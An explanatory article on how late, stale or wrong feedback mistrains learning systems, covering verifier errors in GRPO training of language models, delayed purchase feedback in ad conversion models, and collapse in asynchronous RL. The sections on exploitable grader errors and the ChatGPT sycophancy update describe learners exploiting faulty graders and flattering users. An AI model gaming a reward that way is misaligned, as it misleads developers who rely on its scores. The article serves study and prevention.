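# How Late, Stale or Wrong Feedback Mistrains Learning Systems, and How to Detect It

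## How feedback trains a system, and the ways it can fail

A learning system is a computer program that changes its behaviour using information about how its earlier behaviour turned out. Music and film recommenders, programs that choose which advertisement to show, chatbots and some police forecasting tools learn this way. The information, called a feedback signal, may be a click, a sale, a star rating, a label from a person or a score from another program. Training depends almost entirely on this signal, so if it arrives late, describes an older version of the system or is wrong, the system learns from it just as it would from good information. Engineers have sometimes taken months to notice such faults.

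### The loop

Take a music app that picks the next song for a listener. Its training runs in a circle of five steps:

1. The system acts: the app plays a song.
2. A log records the result: the listener skipped the song after ten seconds.
3. A grader scores the record: a short rule turns a skip into 0 and a finished song into 1.
4. The training program turns the score into an update: it adjusts the app's internal numbers so that songs like this one become a less likely choice for listeners like this one.
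5. The updated system acts again, and the log fills with the results of its new choices.

Step 5 makes such a system different from a weather forecaster, whose mistakes don't affect the weather. The app's choices determine which songs get a score. An error at step 3 therefore changes the next update, which in turn changes the records used for all later updates.

The same circle trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text piece by piece according to probabilities that depend on billions of internal numbers called parameters. When the model gets a maths problem, it writes an answer, which the training software stores. A checking program compares the final line with an answer key and returns 1 or 0. The update makes answers that scored 1 more probable, and the changed model goes on to the next problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),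 a company post about a faulty ChatGPT update, describes ChatGPT's training similarly, but there the ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning (RL). The number an output receives is its *reward*, and the program, trained model or person that assigns it is the *grader*. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. A grader that checks for correctness, say by comparing answers or running software tests, is a *verifier*. Where no such check exists, as with the tone of a letter, developers often grade with a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences to predict which output people would prefer. The learner's current behaviour is its *policy*. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it currently gives to every possible answer.

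### From a score to an update

A 1 or a 0 is a long way from an instruction for changing billions of parameters. The usual bridge is the policy gradient. For each rollout, calculus gives the direction in which to shift the parameters so that this same rollout would become more probable, and the training program multiplies that direction by a number for how good the rollout was. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the rule that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds on fits on one line:

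$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The left side is the change to the parameters θ. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and A, the *advantage*, is the number for quality. A positive A makes the answer more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and an A of zero leaves the model unchanged. Information about whether the answer was good enters only through A, not through the gradient term, so a mistaken grade changes the parameters as much as a correct grade of the same size.

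Developers compute A in several ways. A common one for reasoning tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question many times (64 times in that work), and each answer's advantage is the distance of its reward r from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

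Suppose a model answers a problem four times, answers 1 and 4 are right, and the verifier makes no mistake. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. The update therefore makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, giving all four equal weight.

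If the verifier passes answer 2 by mistake (a *false positive*), the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation drops to about 0.43, and all four advantages change. A *false negative*, in which the verifier fails a correct answer, also changes all four.

| Answer | Correct scores | Answer 2 wrongly passed | Answer 1 wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 (wrong) | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
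| 3 (wrong) | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 (right) | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |

After the false positive, answer 2 gets as much encouragement as the right answers, whose own encouragement falls to little more than half of what it was. Answer 3 is no worse than answer 2 but takes all the discouragement. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows algebraically why one error affects the whole group. Subtracting the group's average reward also subtracts its average error, so if one answer in four is scored a point too high, it ends up three quarters of a point too high and each of the others a quarter of a point too low. Dividing by the new standard deviation then rescales all four values.

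When a model cannot yet solve a problem, it produces no correct answers to offset a false positive. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a group of answers with identical rewards gives the model nothing to learn from, because every advantage in it is zero. The paper puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems. If all eight answers are wrong, accurate grading leaves the model unchanged. If the verifier passes one of the eight by mistake, that answer's advantage is the square root of 7, about 2.65. The whole update is smaller than for an evenly split group (0.33 against 0.5 on Bay and Yearick's measure), but its entire upward push goes to a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that GRPO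 amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Many developers add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind the reward model was trained on, which limits its drift towards odd answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

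### Feedback at the wrong time

*Delay* is the time between an output and the arrival of feedback on it. An advertising model that retrains every night will count Monday's click as a failure if the customer doesn't buy until Thursday. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, advises engineers to begin with outcomes they can observe directly and trace to one action of the system, such as a click on a link, and to leave indirect effects, such as whether the user came back the next day, for later. Clicks arrive sooner, but they are usually further from what the business wants than sales or returning customers.

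How stale data is depends on how much the learner has changed since the data was generated, not on how much time has passed. The basic policy gradient assumes that rollouts come from the current version of the model. Training on those rollouts is *on-policy*, and training on another version's rollouts is *off-policy*. For example, a coding model trains on *stale data* when Friday's version learns from programs that Monday's version wrote, which include mistakes that Friday's version no longer makes.

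Some staleness is routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers apply most of these algorithms slightly off-policy, because they take several update steps on one batch of answers or because the machines that generate answers hold older parameters than the machines that train. GRPO corrects for small gaps by weighting each update by the ratio of the current version's probability for the text to the older version's, and it limits the ratio's effect on the update. Larger gaps can make training less effective. In one comparison in *DeepSeekMath*, training a model on its own fresh answers worked about as well early on as training it on answers from the starting version, but worked better once the two versions had grown apart.

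A reward model may be out of date even when the answers it grades are fresh. If it learned from the clumsy letters of an early version of the policy, it may have no sound basis for ranking the polished letters of a later one. Such a reward model is a *stale grader*. *DeepSeekMath* raises this possibility and tries to address it by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data.

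### Feedback that is wrong

The share of wrong verdicts is a poor guide to the harm they do. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors, meaning what the errors depend on, matters more.

A *random error* is unrelated to anything about the output except whether it is correct, as when a rater occasionally presses the wrong button. In the studies that the survey covers, random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

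A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the output or the task. For example, a checker that compares text character by character rejects "0.5" whenever the answer key has "1/2". Such errors are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A learner trained with such a checker loses credit for correct answers and may adapt its format to the checker, which is a nuisance but seldom does serious harm.

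An *exploitable error* is a systematic false positive whose trigger the learner can find and produce. For example, if a language model acting as grader approves a response that consists of a single colon, a learner that happens to produce one will be rewarded for it every time. An error has no effect on training if its trigger never appears in the learner's outputs, but one that affects a handful of answers at the start can affect most of them later, because each reward makes the trigger more frequent. A low error rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence that the error will stay rare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many set-ups with verifiers have also switched off the KL penalty. This removes one restraint on this kind of drift.

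An *inverted reward* gives high scores to bad behavior and low scores to good behavior. For example, a stray minus sign can give a customer-service bot its highest scores for its rudest replies. In one experiment in the survey, graders with a negated list of criteria drove the learner's score from 23.4 down to 2.9. Graders with an incomplete list did much less damage, since such a list still rewards roughly the right behavior.

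### Feedback that never arrives

*Selective feedback* reaches only some outputs, and the learner's own actions affect which. A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan. Zinkevich describes the same gap in software that logs only the posts a user saw. Nobody can learn from that log why another post stayed hidden, because it contains no hidden posts. Every record in such a log may be accurate, so checking each record will not expose the problem. If a bank wrongly refuses a group of applicants, it gets no repayment records from them, so it trains its next model without evidence that the refusals were a mistake.

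### Why a fault can stay silent

Bad feedback usually doesn't stop a program, as a missing file usually would, because the system can compute an update from any numbers. Zinkevich considers silent failure a bigger problem for machine learning than for other kinds of software. If a table of data stops receiving updates, for example, the system adjusts and still behaves reasonably well, but gradually gets worse. Google Play once used a table that was six months out of date, and just refreshing that table raised the app install rate by 2%.

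The measured reward gives little warning, because it is the number that training raises. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example from training without an answer key, where the grader rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Of 32 attempts, 18 share the same wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. GRPO then assigns an advantage of about +0.88 to each of the 18 and −1.13 to each of the correct ones. If the shared wrong answer spreads from 18 attempts to 24, the average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.75, while at most 8 correct attempts can remain. Once all 32 agree, the reward is perfect and every advantage is zero, so the signal cannot move the model back. Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure in an actual majority-vote run, where the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 training steps while the measured reward kept rising.

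Not every fault makes the learner look good in this way. False negatives lower the measured reward, and an inverted reward can ruin outputs so badly that anyone who reads a few will notice. But someone has to read them, or run a test that does not share the fault. A *held-out evaluation*, a test whose results play no part in training, offers little protection if the same faulty checker marks it. Before the ChatGPT update, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but neither measured the behaviour that made the company withdraw the update. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the learner's outputs also got undeservedly high scores from the "gold" judge, the more trusted model that the researchers had kept aside as their standard of truth.

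Beyond the type of fault, five questions apply to every case that follows: what the signal was for, what broke, what the system learned, how long the fault lasted, and what revealed it. What broke and what the system learned need separate answers, because a fault that slows one model can ruin another. The last two questions matter most for prevention. A planned check can catch the next fault of the same kind, whereas users complain only after the damage has reached them.

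## Advertising models that train before the sales are reported

Many online shops pay for advertising only when it leads to a purchase. The company that places the advertisements bears the cost of clicks that don't produce a sale, so it needs to know how likely a click is to produce one before it bids for space on a web page. Advertisers call the purchase a *conversion* and the share of clicks that lead to one the *conversion rate*. A model predicts this rate for each click from features such as the campaign and the device.

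A purchase may come days after the click. In the meantime, campaigns start and stop and seasons change, so companies retrain the model daily, hourly or continuously. At each retraining, the log contains purchases for some clicks and nothing yet for the rest. The simplest rule is to label the rest as negatives, so every click that leads to a later purchase is a false negative.

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) was the first full treatment of the problem. It used traffic logs from the French advertising company Criteo and found delays of up to a month between click and sale. Criteo released a dataset of about 15 million clicks, which researchers still use for comparisons. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) found that 30% of the purchases in this dataset came within an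 hour of the click, half came after more than a day, and 13% came after more than two weeks. In another count of the same logs, about 60% came within the first day. On either count, a model that retrains every night misses a large part of the sales from the latest day's clicks.

### From missing sales to low bids

Suppose 1,000 people click, 10% of them will buy, and half of the purchases come after the training cut-off. The log then holds 50 purchases and 950 negatives, 50 of them false, and the model learns a rate of 5%. In general:

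$$\text{learned rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share of purchases reported so far}$$

The share can't exceed 1, so the error always points downwards. It is also systematic, because it depends on the age of the click. With the delays that Yasui and colleagues measured and a true rate of 10%, the log would show these rates:

| Age of the clicks | Purchases reported | Rate in the log |
|---|---|---|
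| 1 hour | 30% | 3% |
| 1 day | about 50% | about 5% |
| 2 weeks | 87% | 8.7% |

When a campaign started this morning, many of the purchases its clicks will lead to are not yet in the log, whereas most of an old campaign's purchases are. Since the campaign is one of the model's features, the model learns to predict too few sales for the new one. In Chapelle's study, new campaigns accounted for 11.3% of traffic. The model also underestimates sales for campaigns whose customers take longer to decide.

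The prediction then sets the bid. If the shop pays 40 dollars per purchase, a click with a 10% chance of a sale is worth 4 dollars. A model that has learned 5% values it at 2 dollars and loses the auction to a rival who values it at 3. A lost auction brings no click, so no purchase can correct the estimate. This is selective feedback, like a bank's when it refuses a loan. Late purchases from auctions the model won still push the estimate back up, so the error need not keep growing as it can in police patrol forecasts, but there are fewer of these purchases because the model wins fewer auctions.

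Automatic bidding can add a second error. *Adapting Constrained Markov Decision Process for OCPC Bidding with Delayed Conversions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing systems adjust bids to keep the current cost per purchase near the advertiser's target, without accounting for the delay in recording sales. If 100 clicks at 2 dollars each eventually bring 10 sales, the true cost is 20 dollars per sale. But when only 5 of those sales have been recorded, the cost appears to be 40 dollars, and a system with a target of 30 dollars lowers a bid that it should have raised.

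Yasui and colleagues tested the effect on real bids at the Japanese company CyberAgent. For 14 days, across about a million advertisements, they randomly assigned each bid request to a model that ignored the delay or one that corrected for it. The corrected model bid higher, bringing in 31% more purchases while spending 28% more. Its cost per purchase was 2% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The uncorrected model had therefore been missing purchases that cost about the same as the ones it brought in.

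### A model for the purchase and a model for the wait

Chapelle's solution trains two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other estimates how long buyers take to purchase after clicking. It assumes an exponential distribution, so the chance that an eventual buyer has still not bought a time e after the click is exp(−λe), where λ is larger for faster buyers. Both p and λ depend on the features of the click.

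A click that led to a purchase after a delay d has the likelihood

$$p \cdot \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

which is the probability of a purchase times the density of that particular delay. A click with no purchase after a time e has two possible explanations. Either the person will never buy, with probability 1 − p, or the person will buy but hasn't done so yet. The likelihood adds the two:

$$(1-p) + p\, e^{-\lambda e}$$

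Training searches for the parameters that make the whole log most probable. Right after the click, e is zero and the second expression equals 1 whatever p is, so the record has no influence on the model. After a very long time, the expression shrinks to 1 − p, so the record counts as an ordinary negative. In between, it counts as a partial negative. For example, if 10% of people buy and half of the buyers do so within a day, someone who has not bought after one day has a 5.3% chance of buying (0.05 divided by 0.95). After a week, the chance is below 0.1%. After training, the developers keep the purchase model and discard the delay model.

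Real delays don't follow the exponential curve exactly. Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo logs, with a pattern that varies between campaigns. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates the shape of the delays from the data instead of assuming an exponential curve. Its model predicted conversion rates better than the exponential version on a real dataset.

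### Waiting for labels or training at once

An engineer can avoid modelling the delay by waiting a fixed time before labelling each click. Yasui and colleagues calculate that, with the Criteo delays, labelling about 90% of clicks correctly requires a wait of at least two weeks. Every training example is then at least two weeks old, and the model has no training data from campaigns that started more recently. A shorter wait gives fresher examples but more false negatives.

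*DT-GOL* (2026) describes the general problem with waiting for labels. If they take L steps to arrive, the learner fits the data of L steps ago but has to predict today's. In advertising, this mismatch arises because the market has changed in the meantime. Language models trained on answers from an older version of themselves face a different mismatch, caused by changes in the model itself.

The harm from waiting depends on how fast the market moves. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicted clicks on video advertisements at Twitter. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, they report that a delay of even five minutes in updating the model could do serious damage. But waiting can also help. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) proves that, under the assumptions of a mathematical model, a moderate waiting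 window can work better than immediate labels when the period for collecting data is fixed. The proof doesn't establish how many days an advertiser should wait.

### Weighting the examples

Importance weighting lets a company train on fresh data and compensate for the missing sales. It weights each example so that the totals in the biased log match those of the complete log. In the example of 1,000 clicks, only 50 of the 100 purchases have been recorded, so each recorded purchase gets a weight of 2. Of the 950 negatives, 900 are genuine, so each negative gets a weight of 900/950, or about 0.95. The weighted log then holds 100 purchases and 900 negatives, and the model learns the correct purchase rate of 10%.

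The difficulty is estimating what share of purchases is missing. Yasui and colleagues pick an earlier date, such as a week ago, treat it as the training cut-off, and check which clicks that had not led to a purchase by then have done so since. A separate model learns the weights from these cases. On the Criteo data, this method had a log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.3928, compared with 0.4076 without correction and 0.3989 for Chapelle's model. Training took about 2 hours instead of 140. In offline tests on three of the company's own campaigns, the improvement was statistically significant for the one that tracked purchases for a week, but not for the two that tracked them for one or three days.

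Ktena and colleagues needed a method for a model that trains without pause. Twitter's system entered every advertisement in the training data as a negative the moment a user saw it, and added a second copy, labelled positive, if the user clicked. With 1,000 advertisements and 100 clicks, the model trains on 1,100 records, of which 9.1% are positive. If p is the true click rate and b is the share of positives in this stream, then

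$$b = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

One of the paper's methods trains on the stream as it is and converts each prediction with the second formula, which turns 9.1% back into 10%. Another gives each positive a weight of 1 + p and each negative a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p). The 100 positives then count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, so positives again make up 10% of the total. Since nobody knows p in advance, training uses the model's current estimate, and the paper shows that the updates still move this estimate towards the true rate.

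In a week-long test, in which each method served 1% of Twitter's traffic, the weighted version earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the uncorrected one and raised the rate of paid clicks by 23%. The conversion formula did almost as well. These gains are relative to no correction, and the test ignored advertisers' budgets. On the public Criteo logs, the same methods gained almost nothing, probably because the uncorrected model trained on the original logs, without the false negatives that the researchers had added for the weighted methods, and so had few errors to correct.

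Neither formula helps a campaign in its first hours. If only 50 of the 100 clicks have arrived, the stream holds 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, b is 4.8%, and the formula returns 5%, the same underestimate as before. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the updates from false negatives come before the positives, and suggest time-dependent weights as a next step.

### Correcting the label later

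A late purchase shows which record was wrong, but the model has already trained on it. One loss function in the Twitter study tries to undo the mistaken update. When a click arrives, the training program makes the usual positive update and also moves the parameters in the opposite direction of the earlier negative update. This method did well offline and raised revenue by 37% online, but within two days the model diverged, with unstable training and unusable predictions.

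Later methods combine a wait with corrections. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020), at Alibaba, train after a short wait, weight the examples, and add late purchases to the training data when they arrive. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) also re-enters clicks that turned out to be genuine negatives, so the corrections aren't all purchases. IF-DFM (2026) estimates what a reversed label would have changed by using influence functions, which calculate how much one example moved the model's parameters.

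*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses late purchases only to train a model of the delay. Labels taken an hour after the click can't distinguish a campaign that sells little from one that sells slowly, since a 10% purchase rate with half the sales reported looks the same as a 5% rate with all of them reported. The system, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou uses for its advertising, trains its purchase-rate model on clicks that are an hour old. It uses the delay model to interpret the next batch of one-hour labels.

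When traffic changes, the delays of today's purchases can misrepresent how long buyers usually take. If half of all buyers purchase on the day of the click and half a week later, steady traffic brings equal numbers of quick and slow purchases each day. If traffic triples today, three quarters of today's purchases are quick, although no buyer has become faster. The method therefore compares each purchase with the expected number of buyers from each earlier period. Removing this step lowered accuracy on both of the researchers' datasets.

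They also compared several methods on two datasets, allowing 30 days for a purchase. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. A model trained on one-hour labels had a lower AUC than one trained on the final labels, which no company could have had in time. The table shows the share of that gap each method closed.

| Method | Criteo | Kuaishou |
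|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's joint model | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Importance weights from an earlier cut-off | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| Short wait, weights and late purchases | 43.8% | 36.0% |
| Influence functions | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Late purchases train only the delay model | 81.8% | 72.7% |

The gap is small in absolute terms (0.8353 against 0.8426 on Criteo), and the winning method's designers ran the comparison. They also tested it for eight days on 10% of live traffic, against a model that already used importance weights. Revenue rose by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1%. Even with those weights, the older model predicted 96.1 purchases for every 100 that happened, while the new one predicted 99.

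### When the delay changes

All these corrections use past delays to estimate how many purchases are still missing today. Suppose the weights were set when half of the purchases came before the cut-off. Shoppers then hear of a coming sale, so they click now but wait to buy, and only a quarter of the purchases come in time. The log contains 25 purchases in 1,000 clicks, the old weight of 2 counts them as 50, and the model estimates a purchase rate of about 5% when the true rate is still 10%. If shoppers instead buy sooner, so that 80 purchases come in time, the same weights produce an estimate of about 15.5%, and the company overpays for every click.

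Li and colleagues' method is exact only if buyers within a group, such as those of one type of advertiser on one type of device, keep the same pattern of delays, and if the predicted number of purchases is right on average. They acknowledge that real traffic meets these conditions only approximately. Gaikwad points to the more basic difficulty that the label is missing precisely when the delay exceeds the window. Any correction therefore needs a model of the delay, and it remains an open question under what conditions the data can determine one. Gigli and Stella (2024) keep many plausible estimates of delay and purchase rate and act on one drawn at random, so the system still occasionally shows advertisements with little data and can learn how well they sell.

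A recorded purchase can also be refunded later, which makes its positive label wrong. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with this second delay, between the purchase and the refund.

A test on recent data will not reveal the underestimate, because the same purchases are missing from the test. A model that predicts 5% looks accurate when the log contains 50 purchases in 1,000 clicks. The studies avoided this by waiting nine hours at Twitter, and 30 days for the Criteo data, before scoring the predictions. A company that does the same learns of the error only after that wait. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes an interim score that fills in each missing label with the model's own predicted probability. The score's bias depends on how accurate those probabilities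 are, so a model that underestimates sales also distorts its own interim score. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered the true recall (the share of actual positives that a model identifies) in some real settings, but only partly corrected precision (the share of predicted positives that are right).

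## Language models trained on answers from an older version of themselves

A language model training on maths problems gets feedback much faster than a system that learns from sales, because a checking program can mark an answer almost as soon as the model has written it. But the model may be updated dozens of times before it trains on that answer, so even an accurate mark may describe what an earlier version did.

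### Why developers let answers go stale

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some answers are many times longer than others. Suppose most answers in a batch take one minute and a few take ten. In *synchronous* training, the next update has to wait for the slowest answer, so most of the machines stand idle for nine minutes. *Asynchronous* training divides the machines into one group that writes answers continuously and another that updates the model with whatever answers are ready. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to three times from earlier systems of this kind.

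The machines that generate answers use a copy of the model, which the training program replaces only at intervals. If it replaces the copy every 16 updates, the first update after a replacement uses answers from the current version, the second uses answers from a version one update old, and the sixteenth uses answers from a version 15 updates old. Some systems replace the copy partway through an answer, so the beginning and end of that answer come from different versions.

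Staleness can slow learning even when training doesn't fail. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, only on answers up to a set number of updates old. Higher limits slowed the model's early improvement, and a limit of eight slowed it most.

### What importance ratios can correct

Importance weighting, which advertisers use to make up for missing sales, can also make old answers stand in for new ones. The weight of an answer is its *importance ratio*:

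$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the current version}}{\text{probability of the answer under the old version}}$$

If the old version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the current version gives it 20% of the time, each old copy of that answer gets double weight. Averaged over enough answers, the weighted old data gives the same update as fresh data.

However, the number of answers needed can be enormous. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small shifts multiply. If the current version makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and that answer outweighs the rest of the batch.

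GRPO avoids such extremes by weighting each token separately and limiting the effect of the ratio, typically to a range from 0.8 to 1.2. This limit is called *clipping*. Once a token in a good answer is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was under the old version, GRPO stops raising its probability. In a bad answer, GRPO stops lowering a token's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

Clipping leaves much of the mismatch in place. It checks only the token that the old version wrote. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the probabilities of all the other possible tokens unconstrained. The ratio for a single token also doesn't reflect how the probability of the preceding text has changed. The average and standard deviation used to compute each advantage still come from the old version's answers.

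Yang and colleagues note that the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities even from identical parameters, so some of the mismatch does not come from using an older version of the model. Numerical precision is one cause. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the two programs may also choose different parts for the same token.

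### When training collapses

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness plain GRPO can tolerate. They used clipping and a KL penalty but no further correction for old answers. They trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. For each update, the model answered 256 problems eight times each. A fixed rule scored each answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the grader could not go stale as a reward model can.

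The researchers varied the synchronization interval S, which is the number of updates between successive copies of the model, and the learning rate η, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. A run counted as collapsed when the average reward dropped abruptly and severely. The table shows the update at which this happened. The two models gave identical results.

| Interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
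|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run in which the product of the interval S and the learning rate η was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less remained stable, and every run in which it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. A developer near the limit who wants to double the interval therefore has to halve the learning rate.

Among the runs that collapsed, the interval made no difference to the timing. Each column of the table has a single collapse time, which follows from the learning rate alone:

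$$\text{updates before collapse} \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

With an interval of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the product is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for stable training, and the formula correctly predicts collapse at update 160. With an interval of 8 and the same learning rate, the product is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the run passed update 160 without collapsing. This doesn't contradict the formula, which applies only to unstable runs.

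The formula matches the table less exactly than it appears to. The researchers dated each collapse by the first copy of the model whose answers showed it, so at an interval of 32, the model may have collapsed at any point in the preceding 32 updates. Under the simplest version of their theory, any constant between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ fits the recorded times.

The reward gives no early warning of instability. Unstable runs of the 3B model could improve on both the training problems and the held-out ones before losing these gains, sometimes hundreds of updates into the run. The drop is easy to see in both measures once it happens.

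A lower learning rate can delay collapse without preventing it. At an interval of 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so the learning rates added up to the same total before each collapse. At a slightly lower rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the run continued for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, although the formula for unstable runs predicted collapse at update 400. Runs at three still lower rates also remained stable. These results narrow the threshold for the 3B model at this interval to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, where the threshold is the product of the interval and the learning rate.

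Song and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B at an interval of 16, on a different collection of maths problems. At the three higher learning rates, the model improved rapidly at first, then collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320. The time to collapse was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but with twice the constant. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁷, the model learned more slowly, but the run was still stable after about 800 updates. Both the model and the data had changed, so it is unclear which of them doubled the constant. Song and colleagues also used only one interval, so they didn't test whether the timing of collapse depends on the interval for this model.

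The researchers ran most settings only once. For the 3B model at an interval of 32, they used three random seeds, and at each of the four main learning rates all three runs collapsed in the same batch. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the learning rate stayed constant throughout each run. The numerical threshold is therefore a poor guide for other set-ups. The researchers recommend finding it again with a few trial runs, adjusting the interval and the learning rate together, and then testing the chosen pair for as long as the real training will last.

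### A drift that may sustain itself

Song and colleagues offer an explanation in two parts, of which only the first is a proved property of GRPO. They compare the average update from old answers with the one that fresh answers would have given. If the policy and the update rule change smoothly near the current parameters, the difference obeys

$$\text{error from staleness} \;\le\; C \cdot k \cdot \eta$$

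where k is the number of updates since the last copy and C is a constant. The limit on the error rises with each update and returns to zero when a new copy arrives. Its highest value in each cycle is roughly proportional to S × η, the same product that separates stable from unstable runs.

This bound limits the size of the error but not its direction. Errors that pointed a different way each time would largely cancel out, and errors that opposed the model's latest movement would slow it down. Deriving a collapse therefore also requires the assumption that the errors push the model further in the direction it is already moving.

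They show that one way this can happen is through GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the old version solved a hard problem 10% of the time and the current version solves it 20% of the time. With large groups, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the old version's answers and would be 0.4 for the current version's. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.4 makes the update a third too large, in the direction the model has just moved. On an easy problem whose success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, the update is a quarter too small. In the simplified version of GRPO they analyse, old answers therefore reinforce the drift on problems the model usually fails and dampen it on those it usually solves. The effect vanishes for groups of two or three answers, and other parts of GRPO can work against it.

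The researchers then model what happens if the reinforcing effect is stronger. In their model, the drift sustains itself from one copy to the next when S × η exceeds a certain value. AdamW, the method that turns gradients into parameter changes, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the drift settles at a speed that depends on the learning rate and hardly on the size of the gradient. The researchers also assume that training fails once the parameters have moved a fixed distance from their starting point. At a constant speed, halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of updates needed to cover that distance. The interval affects whether the drift sustains itself, but not the timing once the drift has reached full speed.

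The collapse times fit this model, but they don't establish it. A direct test would compare updates from old and fresh answers at the same point in training and track how far and how straight the parameters move. Song and colleagues leave this to future work.

An earlier experiment conflicts with the claim that the timing of collapse does not depend on S. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the later study, trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with answers from versions 8, 16 or 32 updates old, keeping all other settings fixed. The runs collapsed at about steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, so staler answers led to earlier collapse. This is consistent with the later theory if the drift had not yet reached full speed, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. For now, the threshold in S × η and the independence of the timing from S are best treated as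 separate findings, and the second may hold only in some set-ups.

### Limiting the weight of a few answers

Several methods from 2026 aim to keep the speed of asynchronous training without the collapse. Huang and colleagues start from the importance ratios. In their failed runs, a few answers with very large ratios came to dominate each update shortly before the collapse. They measure this with the *effective sample size*, an old statistical formula for the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted set is worth:

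$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_B)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_B^2}$$

Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, so the update is nearly as unreliable as one based on a single answer. In a run with answers up to ten updates old, the effective sample size fell first. The gap between the old and current policies then widened sharply, and reward and accuracy dropped.

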